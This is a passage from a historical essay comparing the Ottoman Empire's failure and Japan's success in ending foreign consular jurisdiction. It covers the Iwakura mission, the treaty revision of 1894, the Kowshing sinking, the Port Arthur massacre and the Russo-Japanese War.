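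The agreement was voluntary in form, but later financial controls were less so. In January and April 1905 the powers made the government accept a plan that, according to Alloul and colleagues, amounted to giving up fiscal control over its Macedonian provinces. That November, around the time of Joris's trial, the powers sent a joint fleet to enforce further reforms and occupied the islands of Mytilene and Lemnos. France had done something similar a few years earlier to collect debts the Ottomans owed to two bankers, Lorando and Tubini.

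### Religion, debt or rivalry?

In *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (2007), Kayaoglu argues that Western states gave up extraterritoriality once a country had built a unified legal system run by the state. The argument is based on Japan and China, but it also seems to fit the Ottoman failure to win the same concession. The empire had five kinds of court: Islamic courts, the communal courts of the religious minorities, consular courts, mixed courts and the Nizamiye courts. A foreign merchant could not easily predict which court would hear a dispute or what law it would apply.

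But the consular and mixed courts existed because of the foreign privileges, so the powers were partly responsible for the disorder they complained of. Bad courts did not always lead to extraterritoriality either. Kayaoglu notes that Europeans in Uruguay also complained of local injustice and demanded consular jurisdiction, but in 1857 they got only a temporary claims commission, on which Uruguayans held half the seats. The order of events in Turkey also fits the theory poorly, since the powers accepted the end of the capitulations in 1923 and Turkey closed its religious and communal courts in 1924. Legal plurality probably made the powers' refusals easier to defend, and it may have kept some sympathetic foreigners from supporting the Ottoman case, but it does not explain the refusals on its own.

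Debt explains less, because the powers had already refused Ali in 1856, almost two decades before the default. Debt weakened the government later, by leaving it less money for judges and police. After 1881, the Ottomans were also asking for concessions from countries whose investors depended on foreign supervision of Ottoman finances.

Great-power rivalry helped the empire survive but did little to maintain the capitulations. Kayaoglu finds little evidence that the powers used their courts in the empire against one another, which might have allowed the Ottomans to play them off. Even Britain and Greece, whose merchants competed directly in the empire, held the same privileges there, and the Western states stayed united on extraterritoriality at international conferences.

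In 1914 the Ottoman government finally tried to exploit a division among the powers by offering the Allies its neutrality or support in return for abolishing the capitulations. The Allies refused. When the government then cancelled the capitulations unilaterally, Germany and Austria also rejected the move, although the empire was about to enter the war on their side.

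## Japan's law codes and the revision of its treaties, 1871–1911

When the embassies in Constantinople rejected the Ottoman circular of 1881, Japan was also asking the powers to limit their consular courts. In 1894 it persuaded Britain to give up its courts in Japan altogether, and the other powers followed.

Japan had started from a weak position, and its treaty terms had worsened by the late 1860s. In 1866 Sir Harry Parkes, the British minister, led the powers in negotiating a new tariff, which cut import duties of between 5 and 35 per cent to a uniform 5 per cent. Foreigners also had good reason to fear Japanese justice. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) notes that officials commonly tortured suspects and that Japan had no properly published criminal or civil code. The shogun's government, which had signed the treaties, fell in 1868.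 The new government ruled in the name of the emperor Meiji and took over the treaties, which allowed for revision from July 1872.

### The Iwakura mission

In December 1871 Iwakura Tomomi, one of Japan's most senior ministers, sailed for the United States and Europe with several other leaders. *Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources* prints the emperor's letter to the foreign heads of state. The emperor wanted equality with the "civilized nations", but added, "We do not intend to undertake the revision at once." Japan would first study foreign institutions and adopt those that suited it. The government had therefore accepted before the mission left that treaty revision would come after reform.

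In Washington the envoys became more ambitious. JACAR's *Treaty revision negotiations by the Iwakura Mission and their legacy* describes their first formal meeting with Hamilton Fish, the American secretary of state, on 11 March 1872. Fish told them that they could discuss a treaty but had no authority to sign one. The envoys Itō Hirobumi and Ōkubo Toshimichi went back to Japan to get that authority. They returned to Washington on 22 July, the same day the eleventh round of talks ended in another refusal.

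The mission did no better in Europe. According to *Life and Letters of Joseph Hardy Neesima*, a biography of one of the mission's interpreters, the powers would not entrust their citizens to a country with no civil code, no jury trial and a cruel criminal procedure.

The mission was more useful as a study tour. A group from the Ministry of Justice attended law lectures in Paris, and several of its members later became senior judges or drafted major laws. Their minister, Etō Shimpei, valued speed over accuracy. He had ordered a translation of the French civil code as the basis for a Japanese one, although the translator had neither a French-Japanese dictionary nor a teacher.

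### The codes and the courts

Japan's first criminal code to draw on Western ideas appeared in 1873 and still allowed torture, which the government officially abolished in 1879. In 1880 it issued a penal code and a code of criminal procedure, both modelled on French law and drafted by the French adviser Gustave Boissonade.

The constitution of 1889 created an elected house of parliament and allowed judges to be dismissed only through criminal or disciplinary proceedings. A law of 1890 arranged the courts in tiers, from local courts up to a court of cassation. Hoare (1970), in *The Japanese Treaty Ports 1868-1899*, describes the early judges as poorly trained and unsure of their status, but thinks that by 1891 they could claim to be a respectable body, independent of the government.

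The civil code took longest. The government issued one in 1890, but conservatives objected that it would damage the Japanese family, and in 1892 parliament postponed it. New drafters rewrote it, drawing more on German law, and the last parts came out in 1898. Japan therefore had no complete civil code when Britain agreed in 1894 to close its courts in Japan.

Some of the foreign merchants' complaints about Japanese law were justified. In 1878 the British trading house Jardine Matheson began a long lawsuit against the politician Gotō Shōjirō, which showed that Japan had no settled way of dealing with bankrupts. A court would charge a bankrupt only 6 per cent interest on his debts, while he could lend the same money at 12 to 18 per cent, so he could profit by delaying payment. Other complaints were much weaker. One Yokohama newspaper credited Alfred the Great with trial by jury and objected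 that the new codes lacked it.

While the codes were still being drafted, Japan was winning disputes over whether its laws applied to foreigners. Parkes insisted that British subjects had to obey only British law. But in 1876 the British government's lawyers concluded that British subjects were bound by Japanese law unless a treaty exempted them, though only a British court could punish them.

Two cases made Parkes's position look worse. In one, a British judge in Japan partly excused John Hartley, a chemist who had imported opium in breach of the treaty, on the ground that the treaty could not have been intended to ban a useful medicine. Lord Salisbury, the foreign secretary, preferred conceding Japan's demands over drugs to having the faults of the consular system "paraded before the world", as Hoare puts it. In the other, a German warship escorted the steamer Hesperia out of quarantine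 during the cholera epidemic of 1879. Ulysses Grant, the former American president, reportedly said that Japan would have been justified in sinking the steamer. From 1881 Britain issued Japanese regulations to its subjects unchanged.

The Japanese government also made extraterritoriality inconvenient for the foreigners who benefited from it. It would not let them trade in the interior unless they accepted Japanese jurisdiction. From the early 1880s it refused to protect their trade marks and patents, because they were not subject to the penalties in Japan's trade mark and patent laws. A Japanese competitor could therefore register a foreign firm's trade mark.

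### Inoue's foreign judges and the Normanton

The American convention of 1878 had failed because it required every other treaty power to agree. Inoue Kaoru, the next foreign minister, turned from tariffs to jurisdiction. His first proposal, in 1880, was that Japanese courts should try foreigners only in civil cases worth up to $500 and in criminal cases with a maximum sentence of three months. The Dutch minister leaked the plan to a newspaper, and the powers rejected it.

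Inoue then tried to negotiate with all the powers together. *American Foreign Relations*, a reference work, reports that the ministers of twelve treaty powers attended a preparatory conference in Tokyo in January 1882. Japan proposed to end consular jurisdiction in five years, with foreign judges sitting in Japanese courts in the meantime. In return, it offered to open the whole country to foreigners. Inoue also built the Rokumeikan, a Western-style hall where Japanese officials could entertain foreign guests and show them how modern Japan had become.

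A formal conference opened in May 1886 and approved a draft convention. Under it, foreign judges would sit in cases involving foreigners, and Japan would submit its new codes and the organization of its courts to the powers for approval. This was more than Japan had been able to get in 1880, but it required a large concession. Foreign governments would have a say in codes that governed every Japanese subject, whereas the consular courts mostly affected a few ports.

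In October 1886, during the negotiations, the British steamer Normanton sank while sailing from Yokohama to Kobe. Samurai Archives' *Normanton* reports that the captain and twenty-five other Europeans escaped in the lifeboats. All twenty-five Japanese passengers died, as did the twelve Chinese and Indian crew members. The British consular court in Kobe cleared the captain and crew. After a public outcry in Japan, a higher British court tried the captain, John Drake, and found him guilty of criminal negligence. An encyclopedia article, *Normanton incident*, gives his sentence as three months in prison.

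The second verdict showed that the British system could correct itself, but only after public pressure, and a British court still made the final decision. The case made the abstract question of jurisdiction easy for newspaper readers to follow. It might have won support for any plan to try foreigners in Japanese courts, but Inoue's plan would have put foreign judges on the bench, and opponents could ask whether those judges would treat a British captain any differently.

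Boissonade advised against the plan, and Tani Kanjō, a minister who had recently returned from Europe, attacked it and left the cabinet. In 1887 Inoue suspended the conference and resigned. Japanese opposition had prevented him from accepting a much larger concession than the modest one he requested in 1880, which foreign opposition had blocked.

### Ōkuma's plan and the bomb

Inoue's successor, Ōkuma Shigenobu, negotiated secretly with one power at a time. He also restricted foreign judges to the highest court. In February 1889 the American minister signed a treaty that would end his country's consular courts in five years, and Germany and Russia signed similar ones. Separate negotiations made it harder for the powers to form a common front, and gave each power some reason to fear that, if it delayed, its rivals would gain access to Japan's interior first.

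On 19 April 1889, however, *The Times* of London published Ōkuma's terms. A Japanese newspaper, *Nippon*, began printing them at the end of May, apparently with the help of Komura Jutarō, an official in Ōkuma's ministry. Critics argued that the constitution, then only a few months old, reserved public office for Japanese subjects and so ruled out foreign judges. In October a nationalist threw a bomb at Ōkuma's carriage. Ōkuma lost a leg, the cabinet fell, and Japan abandoned the plan. The American treaty was already in trouble because the new American minister in Tokyo opposed it, and the secretary of state never sent it to the Senate.

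After the bombing, no Japanese government could accept foreign judges. The next foreign minister, Aoki Shūzō, refused to have them and argued that a country with Western-style codes and a parliament did not need them. In 1890 Britain agreed in principle, provided that its courts in Japan stayed open for five more years and that the new codes had worked satisfactorily for at least one year before those courts closed. Foreign residents of Yokohama held a large protest meeting that September, but the big trading firms stayed away and the governments took little notice. Aoki resigned in 1891, after a Japanese policeman wounded the visiting heir to the Russian throne, and the talks lapsed.

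### Aoki, Mutsu and the treaty of 1894

Mutsu Munemitsu became foreign minister in August 1892 and reopened the negotiations the following summer, starting with Britain. He assigned them to Aoki, then minister in Berlin. Their draft offered British subjects the right to live, travel and trade throughout Japan once the consular courts had closed. Suzuki (2015) uses British and Japanese records in *Relationship with Distance* to show that Japanese politics nearly wrecked the talks again.

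In November 1892 the British steamer Ravenna collided with a Japanese warship, the Chishima, and seventy-four Japanese sailors drowned. A British court in Yokohama blamed the steamer, but the British Supreme Court in Shanghai reversed the decision and blamed the warship. Many Japanese were furious. Some activists now opposed treaty revision because they would rather keep the unequal treaties than let foreigners live in the interior. In late 1893 a mob attacked the chaplain of the British legation in Tokyo.

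Aoki warned that Britain would sign only if it trusted the government to resist these activists. The government arrested the chaplain's attackers, and at the end of December it dissolved the lower house, which had criticized its policy on the treaties. Maurice de Bunsen, who was in charge of the legation, advised London on 12 January 1894 to negotiate while this "strong and friendly" government lasted.

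Francis Bertie, a senior Foreign Office official, agreed the next day, and his memorandum gives the clearest evidence of why Britain moved. If Britain delayed, he wrote, party politics might drive a Japanese government to denounce the old treaty, and Britain would lose its trading rights and get nothing in return. He continued, "we are not locally in a position to enforce our existing Treaty rights." Japan had 70,000 well-armed troops, nearly completed coastal defences and a navy almost as strong as China's. Bertie added that Japan, China and Britain all wanted to keep Russia out of Korea. Lord Rosebery, then foreign secretary, accepted his advice.

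By July the treaty was ready, but Japan and China both had troops in Korea and were close to war. Aoki went to the Foreign Office on 14 July to sign. Officials there had a report that Japan's minister in Korea had demanded the dismissal of a British naval adviser, and they told Aoki they could not go ahead if it was true. Mutsu cabled a denial, and Aoki and Lord Kimberley, the new foreign secretary, signed on 16 July. A week later Japanese troops stormed the royal palace in Seoul, and on 25 July the Japanese navy sank a British-owned ship carrying Chinese soldiers.

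### Did law or arms earn the treaty?

Britain and Japan signed the treaty before the fighting with China began, so Japan cannot have earned it by winning the war. Britain was probably not rewarding an expected victor either. The historian Sasaki Yō argues that British ministers had concluded by July that Japan was the stronger side, and a British intelligence report did rate Japan's navy above China's northern fleet. Suzuki replies that Vice-Admiral Fremantle, who commanded the British squadron in the region, expected China to win, as did many other Western observers. In July the approaching war endangered the treaty, as the trouble over the naval adviser showed.

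Japan's military strength still mattered, because with it Britain would have found it hard to keep its privileges by force. The Ottomans never had this advantage, and European fleets could still seize their islands in 1905. Fear of Russia cannot explain the difference, since Britain had fought a war to protect the Ottoman Empire from Russia and still kept its own courts there. Rosebery did call Japan "a bulwark against Russia", but he wrote this on 30 July 1894, two weeks after the treaty.

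The codes help to explain why Britain had agreed in principle by 1890 to revise the treaties, before it began to worry about Japanese coastal defences as Bertie did. Between the refusals of 1872 and the draft convention of 1886, Japan abolished torture, issued a modern penal code and built a system of courts. Kayaoglu's theory about unified, state-run law fits these years fairly well, but it fits July 1894 less well because the civil code was still unfinished.

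Hoare gives more weight to the powers' rivalry over trade, the growth of Japanese public opinion and the practical failure of the consular system. Hugh Fraser, the British minister in Tokyo, had written in 1890 that the question was whether consular jurisdiction could survive, not whether it was desirable. Legal reform seems to have made revision acceptable to Britain, while the risk that Japan would cancel the treaty, which Britain could not prevent, made further delay unattractive.

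### What each side gave

Under Article XX of the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*, as reproduced in the World and Japan Database, British jurisdiction would end completely and pass to Japanese courts, without foreign judges or transitional mixed courts. The foreign settlements would become part of the surrounding Japanese towns.

In return, Japan let British subjects live, travel and trade anywhere in the country and lease land for homes and businesses, although they still could not own it. British ships could go on carrying cargo between most of the ports already open to them. Japan also undertook to join the international conventions on copyright and industrial property before the British courts closed, which would give foreign firms the protection Japan had withheld.

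The new tariff raised duties on many British goods, but within fixed limits. The duty would be 10 per cent on cotton cloth, 8 per cent on cotton yarn and 5 per cent on iron rails. Britain also kept its most-favoured-nation rights.

Article XXI delayed the treaty, including all its changes in jurisdiction, for at least five years and required Japan to give a year's notice before it began. A separate Japanese note dealt with the operation of the codes, and American Foreign Relations describes the treaty's start as depending on the codes working satisfactorily. Britain had therefore made its promise before Japan completed its legal reforms but did not have to carry it out until afterwards.

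Japan still needed the other powers to agree, and some of them made demands in return. Sir Ernest Satow, who became British minister in 1895, heard from a former journalist that Germany wanted an order for two warships before it would sign. Most of the new treaties took effect on 17 July 1899, and the French and Austrian ones followed on 4 August. The foreign residents who had predicted disaster saw no sudden wave of arrests.

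### Immigration, leases and tariffs after 1899

The treaty with Britain gave each country's subjects the right to live and travel in the other, but this right did not automatically cover the places where many Japanese emigrants wanted to go. Article XIX left out India, Canada, New Zealand, the Australian colonies and several others unless Britain gave notice within two years that they would join. Several Australian colonies and British Columbia wanted to keep Japanese immigrants out. Saionji Kinmochi, then acting foreign minister, was angry that they grouped the Japanese with the Chinese. When the United States signed its own treaty with Japan in November 1894, it also insisted on keeping its power to restrict immigrant labour.

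A dispute over property lasted longer. Foreigners in the old settlements held land from the Japanese government on perpetual leases at fixed rents. Article XVIII confirmed these leases and barred Japan from imposing new conditions "in respect of such property". Japan then charged its ordinary house tax on the buildings, arguing that the leases covered only the land. Britain, France and Germany argued that the leases covered the buildings too.

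The four governments took the House Tax case to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The tribunal had a French member, a Japanese member and a Norwegian president. In May 1905 it decided by two votes to one, with the Japanese member dissenting, that the leases exempted the buildings as well as the land from any tax they did not mention. Japan was then winning a war against Russia, but it could not charge an ordinary local tax on a British merchant's warehouse in Yokohama. The judgment was damaging partly because Japan had followed the accepted procedure by submitting a legal question to a court. It lost on wording that it had accepted in 1894.

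Tariffs were a larger problem. After 1899 Japan could set its general rates, but its treaties still fixed low duties on the main goods from Britain, France and Germany. Komura, who had apparently helped to leak Ōkuma's terms, was foreign minister in July 1910, when Japan gave a year's notice that it would end these treaties, as they allowed. Some of the planned duties on British goods were three to five times the old ones.

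British manufacturers protested, and some British critics threatened the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902. Komura wanted Japan to lower its duties only in return for concessions, but Britain already admitted most Japanese goods free and had almost nothing left to reduce. The negotiators eventually agreed that Britain would keep certain Japanese goods, such as silk and lacquerware, free of duty, and Japan would lower its new rates on British textiles and iron. After one year either side could give notice to change the arrangement. Cortazzi and colleagues regard this clause as practically the same as full tariff autonomy, because Japan could now withdraw its concessions.

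Japanese critics objected that Japan had cut its duties while Britain had merely promised not to introduce any. The bargain was unequal, but Japan had made the concession to protect an alliance it wanted, and could withdraw the concession when it chose. The treaty took effect on 17 July 1911. The negotiators had also tried to replace the perpetual leases with ordinary ownership but could not agree on compensation, and the two countries did not settle that question until 1937.

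## Japan's wars of 1894–95 and 1904–05: victory and the laws of war

When fighting with China began in July 1894, Britain had just promised to close its courts in Japan, but most other powers had not yet signed similar treaties, and no European government regarded Japan as a great power. The war also tested whether Japan would observe the laws of war. This was one of the requirements on Gong's list, and Japan could not meet it by publishing a legal code, because a state can show that it observes these laws only when it is at war.

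### Conscripts, staff officers and ships

A law of 1873 made Japanese men of every class liable to three years' military service from the age of twenty. This ended the samurai's claim to be the country's only soldiers, and in 1876 the government ended their hereditary stipends. In 1878 the army created a General Staff on the Prussian model to plan campaigns. The General Staff answered to the emperor instead of the war minister. A Prussian major, Jakob Meckel, began teaching at the staff college in 1885.

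Military spending rose quickly in the 1880s. In *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society* (2005), Shogo Suzuki calculates that the armed forces took 16 per cent of the government's general budget in 1882 and 29 per cent in 1889. The government used an anti-Japanese riot in Korea in 1882 as the occasion for an eight-year plan of military expansion. The spending also served as industrial policy. The government sold most of its factories in the mid-1880s, but military orders kept struggling private shipbuilders and machine makers in business, and the arsenals spread Western techniques.

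China was arming too. Its dockyard at Fuzhou built forty ships, and by 1894 the two countries' fleets were of similar total tonnage. However, China had no central budget and provincial leaders controlled the spending. New officials often abandoned their predecessors' projects. Shogo Suzuki considers Japan's central direction the most important difference between the two programmes. He is explaining industrial growth, but central direction probably also helped Japan to fight as one country, while much of China's military strength stayed under regional commanders.

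### Jurists with the army and the fleet

Japan's leaders had learned early to think of international law as a technique. In March 1873 Bismarck told the Iwakura mission at a dinner in Berlin that the great powers followed international law when it suited them and otherwise preferred force. *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* (Lai 2014) treats the visit as a turning point, because the envoys had left home hoping to persuade the powers with the law itself. The writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, who was close to the government, described international law in 1872 as the principle of heaven, but in 1878 he wrote that a hundred volumes of it could not equal the power of a cannon.

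The Japanese government set out to become expert in international law, especially the law of war. The emperor's declaration of war on 1 August 1894 promised to observe international law, and Japanese jurists wrote handbooks on the subject for the forces. One of them, Ariga Nagao, accompanied the Second Army as its legal adviser, and Takahashi Sakuyé did the same job for the fleet.

Ariga and Takahashi both reported that Japan had behaved extremely well. The government issued an ordinance to protect Chinese residents in Japan, and it licensed no privateers (private ships with permission to capture enemy merchant vessels). Ariga wrote that the Japanese Red Cross treated wounded soldiers from both sides, and that the army paid for the goods it requisitioned and tried to prevent cholera and smallpox in the towns it occupied. Takahashi added that the Japanese freed many thousands of Chinese fighters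 who had surrendered at the naval base of Weihaiwei.

Ariga and Takahashi also made sure that Europeans could read about Japan's conduct of the war. Ariga travelled to Europe soon after it ended and published *La Guerre sino-japonaise au point de vue du droit international* in Paris in 1896, with a preface by the French jurist Paul Fauchille. Takahashi studied in England, and his book of cases from the naval war came out at Cambridge in 1899. Its preface was by T. E. Holland, the Oxford jurist who had compared the Ottoman settlements of 1856 and 1878. A year later Takahashi published a volume in German of comments on the book.

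These works are good evidence of the orders Japan gave and the reputation it wanted, but weaker evidence of what soldiers did. Both authors had worked for the forces they described, and both presented their books as plain records of fact, so readers could easily assume that anything missing had not happened.

### The sinking of the Kowshing

Japan faced its first legal dispute a week before it declared war. The Kowshing, a British-owned steamer flying the British flag, left the Chinese port of Taku on about 23 July 1894. According to a British naval court's finding, reproduced in *Loss of the Kowshing*, she was carrying 1,100 Chinese troops to Korea and had no other cargo. Japanese and Chinese warships had already fought nearby on the morning of 25 July when the Japanese cruiser Naniwa signalled her to stop at about nine.

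The Naniwa's captain, Tōgō Heihachirō, ordered the steamer to follow him. The steamer's British captain agreed, but the Chinese soldiers aboard refused to let him and demanded to return to Taku. After four hours of negotiation, Tōgō told the Europeans to leave the ship and then opened fire. The steamer sank within the hour. Japanese boats rescued most of the European officers. Li Hongzhang, the official who managed much of China's diplomacy, reported that foreign warships had picked up 252 survivors.

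British newspapers called the sinking piracy and an insult to the flag. John Westlake, a leading authority on international law, wrote to *The Times* in Japan's defence, and Holland followed on 6 August with a letter that he later reprinted in *Letters to "The Times" upon War and Neutrality* (1921). Holland conceded that sinking the ship in peacetime, or before her crew knew of a war, would have been "a gross outrage". But he argued that a war could legally begin with a hostile act, without a declaration. In his view, Tōgō's officers committed an act of war when they boarded the Kowshing and threatened her, and this also gave her crew notice that a war existed.

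Holland reasoned that from then on she was a neutral ship carrying troops for one side. The Japanese had the right to take her before a prize court, which decides whether a captor may keep a ship. Since they could not put a crew aboard among 1,100 hostile soldiers, they were entitled to use whatever force was needed to make her obey. She was also part of a military expedition, which they had the right to stop. Holland concluded that Japan owed Britain no apology and the owners no compensation.

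The argument followed the law of the time, but it allowed an attacker to create, by attacking, the state of war that made the attack lawful. The war's starting date also mattered. Takahashi put it at 25 July, which the Japanese government officially accepted. By that dating, the Kowshing had sailed in peacetime, on an ordinary commercial charter. Ariga preferred 23 July, when Japanese troops entered the royal palace in Seoul.

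Holland also left out the treatment of the men in the water. In August he thought that the evidence was insufficient and that the matter in any case concerned only the rights of the two enemies, not Britain's. In October *The Times* published the evidence of the ship's chief officer, Lewis Tamplin. According to *The Spectator*, Tamplin confirmed that the Japanese had, despite his protests, sent an armed boat to destroy two lifeboats full of Chinese soldiers.

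The British government had meanwhile changed its position. In early August the Spectator had reported that Lord Kimberley, the foreign secretary, was insisting on the fullest inquiry. *The Sinking of the S.S. Kowshing* (Howland, 2008) dates the first sign of a shift to 9 August, when Bertie recorded a talk with the secretary of the Japanese legation, who argued that a war could exist without a declaration. The Foreign Office then went further than jurists such as Holland, who had said that the owners had no claim. It decided that they did, and that China should pay it.

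Luo Fenglu, the Chinese minister in London, contested this in the late 1890s, citing English judges and textbooks. China still paid for the ship in 1903, nine years after Japan sank it. Howland concludes that Britain mainly wanted to support its own commerce and encourage Japan's position in East Asia. The jurists gave Britain a respectable reason not to pursue Japan, but their reasoning did not require China to pay.

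### Port Arthur

On 21 November 1894 Japanese troops captured Port Arthur, a fortified naval base in north-eastern China. They found the mutilated remains of Japanese soldiers displayed there, and over the following days they killed large numbers of unarmed people.

Several Western reporters were with the Second Army. James Creelman of the *New York World* cabled on 11 December that the Japanese had killed "practically the entire population in cold blood" over three days. He called the massacre "the first stain upon Japanese civilisation" in the cable, which is reprinted in Far Outliers' *Reporting from the Sino-Japanese War, 1894* (2005). The foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, replied in the same newspaper. In his statement, quoted in *A Tale of Darkest Massacre*, he conceded that soldiers "transported with rage at the mutilation of their comrades" had broken through all restraints. Mutsu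 promised an inquiry, but the government punished nobody.

Accounts of the scale of the killing differ greatly. Holland wrote that the killing of non-combatants, including women and children, went on for four days after the first day. He repeated a report that only thirty-six Chinese remained alive in the town, spared by the Japanese to bury the dead. Takahashi, who had watched from a warship, admitted only a few civilian deaths from stray fire. Ariga estimated that there were about 2,000 bodies in the streets, about 500 of them non-combatants, and said he had seen only two dead women.

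Ariga had good reason to keep his count of the civilian dead low, but he still put it in the hundreds. He also acknowledged that the army had killed prisoners several days after the battle, supposedly because they tried to resist or escape, and he judged the commander's excuses untenable under international law.

The reports came while the US Senate had still to approve a new treaty with Japan that would end American consular courts there. The treaty was dated 22 November, the day after Japanese troops entered Port Arthur. Walter Gresham, the secretary of state, warned the Japanese minister in Washington that approval would be difficult if the reports were true. Japan's ministers in six Western capitals sent home alarmed telegrams, and Lai says that the Japanese government bribed newspapers and published its own explanation.

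The Senate consented to the treaty in February 1895. Mutsu's quick statement may have helped, and so may Japan's success in the war. Busselle's *The United States and the Sino-Japanese War 1894-1895* describes how American leaders had expected a stalemate and revised their view of Japan after its victories. The massacre put the treaty at some risk for about two months but had no legal consequences for Japan.

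In 1895 Holland called Japan's conduct at Port Arthur detestable. Apart from that "lamentable outburst of savagery", he thought Japan had followed the laws of war in a manner worthy of the most civilized nations of western Europe. China, he wrote, had shown no sign of accepting them. He described Japan before the war as a member of the family of nations on probation, and China as only a candidate. The Japanese government was so pleased with his assessment that it gave its officers a translation.

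### "Civilization" as a weapon against China

Lai uses this material to argue, against Gong, that there was never a standard of civilization that a state could meet to gain admission, because the jurists did not agree on one. The English jurist T. J. Lawrence required some degree of civilization for membership but thought it "difficult to define the exact amount". T. A. Walker called the term "purely relative". "Civilization" still had legal consequences, and because it had no fixed meaning, a government could define it to suit itself.

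Japanese writers presented Japan as civilized by contrasting it with China. Fukuzawa described the war of 1894–95 as one "between civilization and barbarism" and raised a large sum for it. Ariga compared the Chinese to Turks, Arabs and American Indians, and the Japanese to the French, British and Germans. He and Takahashi contrasted Japan's hospitals and ordinances with the conduct of Chinese soldiers, who beheaded the dead and killed captives. Some of these charges were true, but the comparison made a Japanese invasion look like an example of good conduct and the Port Arthur massacre look like an exception.

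China hardly answered, and Lai points out that it had no law schools and no professional international lawyers. Its officials relied on translations by an American missionary, W. A. P. Martin, that made international law sound like a natural moral order. During the war, Chinese ministers in Europe were mostly busy buying munitions. The merchant and writer Zheng Guanying did publish a pamphlet on Port Arthur, with twelve pictures, but no copy seems to survive, whereas many university libraries hold the works of Ariga and Takahashi.

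Lai's argument explains very well why Holland saw the war as he did, but it explains less about what Japan gained. Lai suggests that if Japan had lost or behaved badly, the powers might have nullified the new treaties. Britain's treaty gave Britain no right to do this, although the powers that had not yet signed could have held back. The Kowshing claim also counts against his argument. Lai says that in 1894 China lacked a diplomat who could argue international law in English with the British government. Luo Fenglu could do this, but he still lost the claim, because China had by then been defeated and better arguments could not make up for that.

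Shahabuddin thinks Japan's use of the word had older roots. Japanese rulers had once adopted the Chinese idea of a civilized centre surrounded by barbarians, put Japan at the centre and claimed superiority over Korea, which never accepted the claim. On this view, Japan was using European terms to make a kind of claim it had made before.

### The Triple Intervention and the British alliance

China made peace at Shimonoseki on 17 April 1895, agreeing to pay an indemnity and cede Taiwan and the Liaodong peninsula, which includes Port Arthur. Six days later Russia, Germany and France advised Japan to give the peninsula back. They said that Japanese possession would threaten Beijing and the independence of Korea, and Russia had ships in the region to support the advice. Members of the Japanese parliament compiled a book of precedents on interventions and arbitration, but the precedents were no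 use without an ally. Japan gave way in May and accepted a larger indemnity instead. In 1898 Russia leased Port Arthur for itself.

The intervention is the clearest evidence that neither victory nor a good legal reputation was enough in 1895. Japan had beaten the largest state in Asia and had just received Holland's praise, yet three powers made it give up the main territory it had won on the mainland. Britain neither joined them nor helped Japan. The Japanese government responded by expanding its navy and army further, which the Chinese indemnity helped to fund.

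In the summer of 1900 Chinese soldiers and anti-foreign rebels besieged the legations in Beijing, and a soldier killed the German minister. Japan supplied the largest contingent of the international force that relieved the legations. The different reactions to this siege and to Port Arthur show that jurists cared about lawful conduct, but much more when the victims were Europeans. Lawrence, who in 1895 had been hopeful about China's entry into the community of international law, excluded it in 1901 and cited the attacks on diplomats. Japan was still included, although its soldiers had killed far more people at Port Arthur, where the victims were Chinese.

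Britain and Japan signed an alliance on 30 January 1902. Each agreed to remain neutral if the other went to war with one power over its interests in China or Korea, and to fight if a second power joined the enemy. France therefore could not help Russia against Japan without facing the Royal Navy. Britain gained an ally with a strong Pacific fleet to counter Russia's.

The 1902 alliance obliged Britain and Japan to help each other. By contrast, the guarantee that three powers gave the Ottoman Empire in April 1856 was one-sided, and the sultan was not even a party to it. Britain wanted the help of Japan's navy, but it could hardly have made such an alliance while its consuls were still trying British sailors in Yokohama.

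### The war with Russia

On 8 February 1904, after talks over Manchuria and Korea had failed, Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, two days before declaring war. The same day, another Japanese squadron entered the harbour of Chemulpo in Korea, which had declared itself neutral. *The War in the Orient* remarks that China and Korea were too weak to maintain their neutrality, and that the belligerents "fell into the habit of treating their territory as personal property".

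Russia protested against the surprise attack. Kaneko Kentarō, whom Japan had sent to explain its case in the United States, told reporters that international law did not require a declaration. Holland had defended Japan on the same ground in 1894. But the dispute persuaded many jurists that the old rule was bad, and a convention signed at The Hague in 1907 required a declaration or an ultimatum before hostilities. As Holland noted, the delegates deliberately set no interval between the warning and the attack, so the convention gave victims little protection.

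In *Sovereignty and the Laws of War* (2011), Howland calls the Russo-Japanese War the first in which both sides pledged to follow the international laws of war. Japan again prepared its case carefully. In *International Law Applied to the Russo-Japanese War* (1908), Takahashi recalls that when the war began, the Foreign Ministry commissioned him and two colleagues to advise it. He was not a neutral witness, since all three belonged to a group of seven professors who had publicly called for war.

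Japan captured more than 70,000 Russians. Takahashi documents their treatment in detail, down to their pay, their postal rights and the return of dead soldiers' belongings. Japan housed them in barracks by religious denomination and let them out for exercise if they gave their parole, a promise not to escape. Takahashi's tables list prisoners' offences and punishments and count the men to whom Japan gave artificial limbs and eyes. His documents also include an American vice-consul's investigation of how prisoners were treated. Nothing comparable to the Port Arthur massacre damaged Japan's name in the West during this war.

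Port Arthur surrendered in January 1905. In May Tōgō, now an admiral, destroyed the Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic to relieve the port. Under the peace treaty signed at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in September, Russia accepted Japan's predominance in Korea and handed over its railway in southern Manchuria, the southern half of Sakhalin and the lease of Port Arthur. No power made Japan give any of this back. But Russia paid no indemnity, and crowds who had expected one rioted in Tokyo.

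### Okakura's complaint

The art historian Okakura Kakuzō, who was working in Boston, wrote bitterly in *The Book of Tea* (1906) that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the gentle arts of peace, and called it civilized once it began "wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields".

He was wrong to credit the wars with ending the consular courts. Britain signed the treaty giving up its courts before the war with China, and the last consular courts closed five years before the war with Russia. Winning a war did not always end foreign jurisdiction either, since the capitulations survived after the Ottoman Empire defeated Greece in 1897.

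Okakura was largely right about rank. By European custom, only the most important states exchanged ambassadors, while lesser capitals received ministers, who headed legations. By 1899 Japan had a constitution, legal codes and jurisdiction over foreigners, but the powers still sent it ministers. Britain raised its legation in Tokyo to an embassy at the end of 1905, and the United States, Germany and France did so in 1906. No legal reform in those months can explain the change. The title of ambassador reflected power more than law, since European ambassadors had long resided in Constantinople while consuls tried foreigners there.

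Lawful conduct made Japan's victories easier for other governments to accept. It gave the jurist T. E. Holland grounds for treating Port Arthur as an exception, and it gave Britain a partner it could defend to its own public. But it did not let Japan keep Liaodong in 1895 or win the house tax case at The Hague in May 1905. The strongest evidence that it mattered is that the American treaty was in most danger when Japan had clearly broken the laws of war, and that the Japanese government worked hard to avoid doing so again in front of Western observers.

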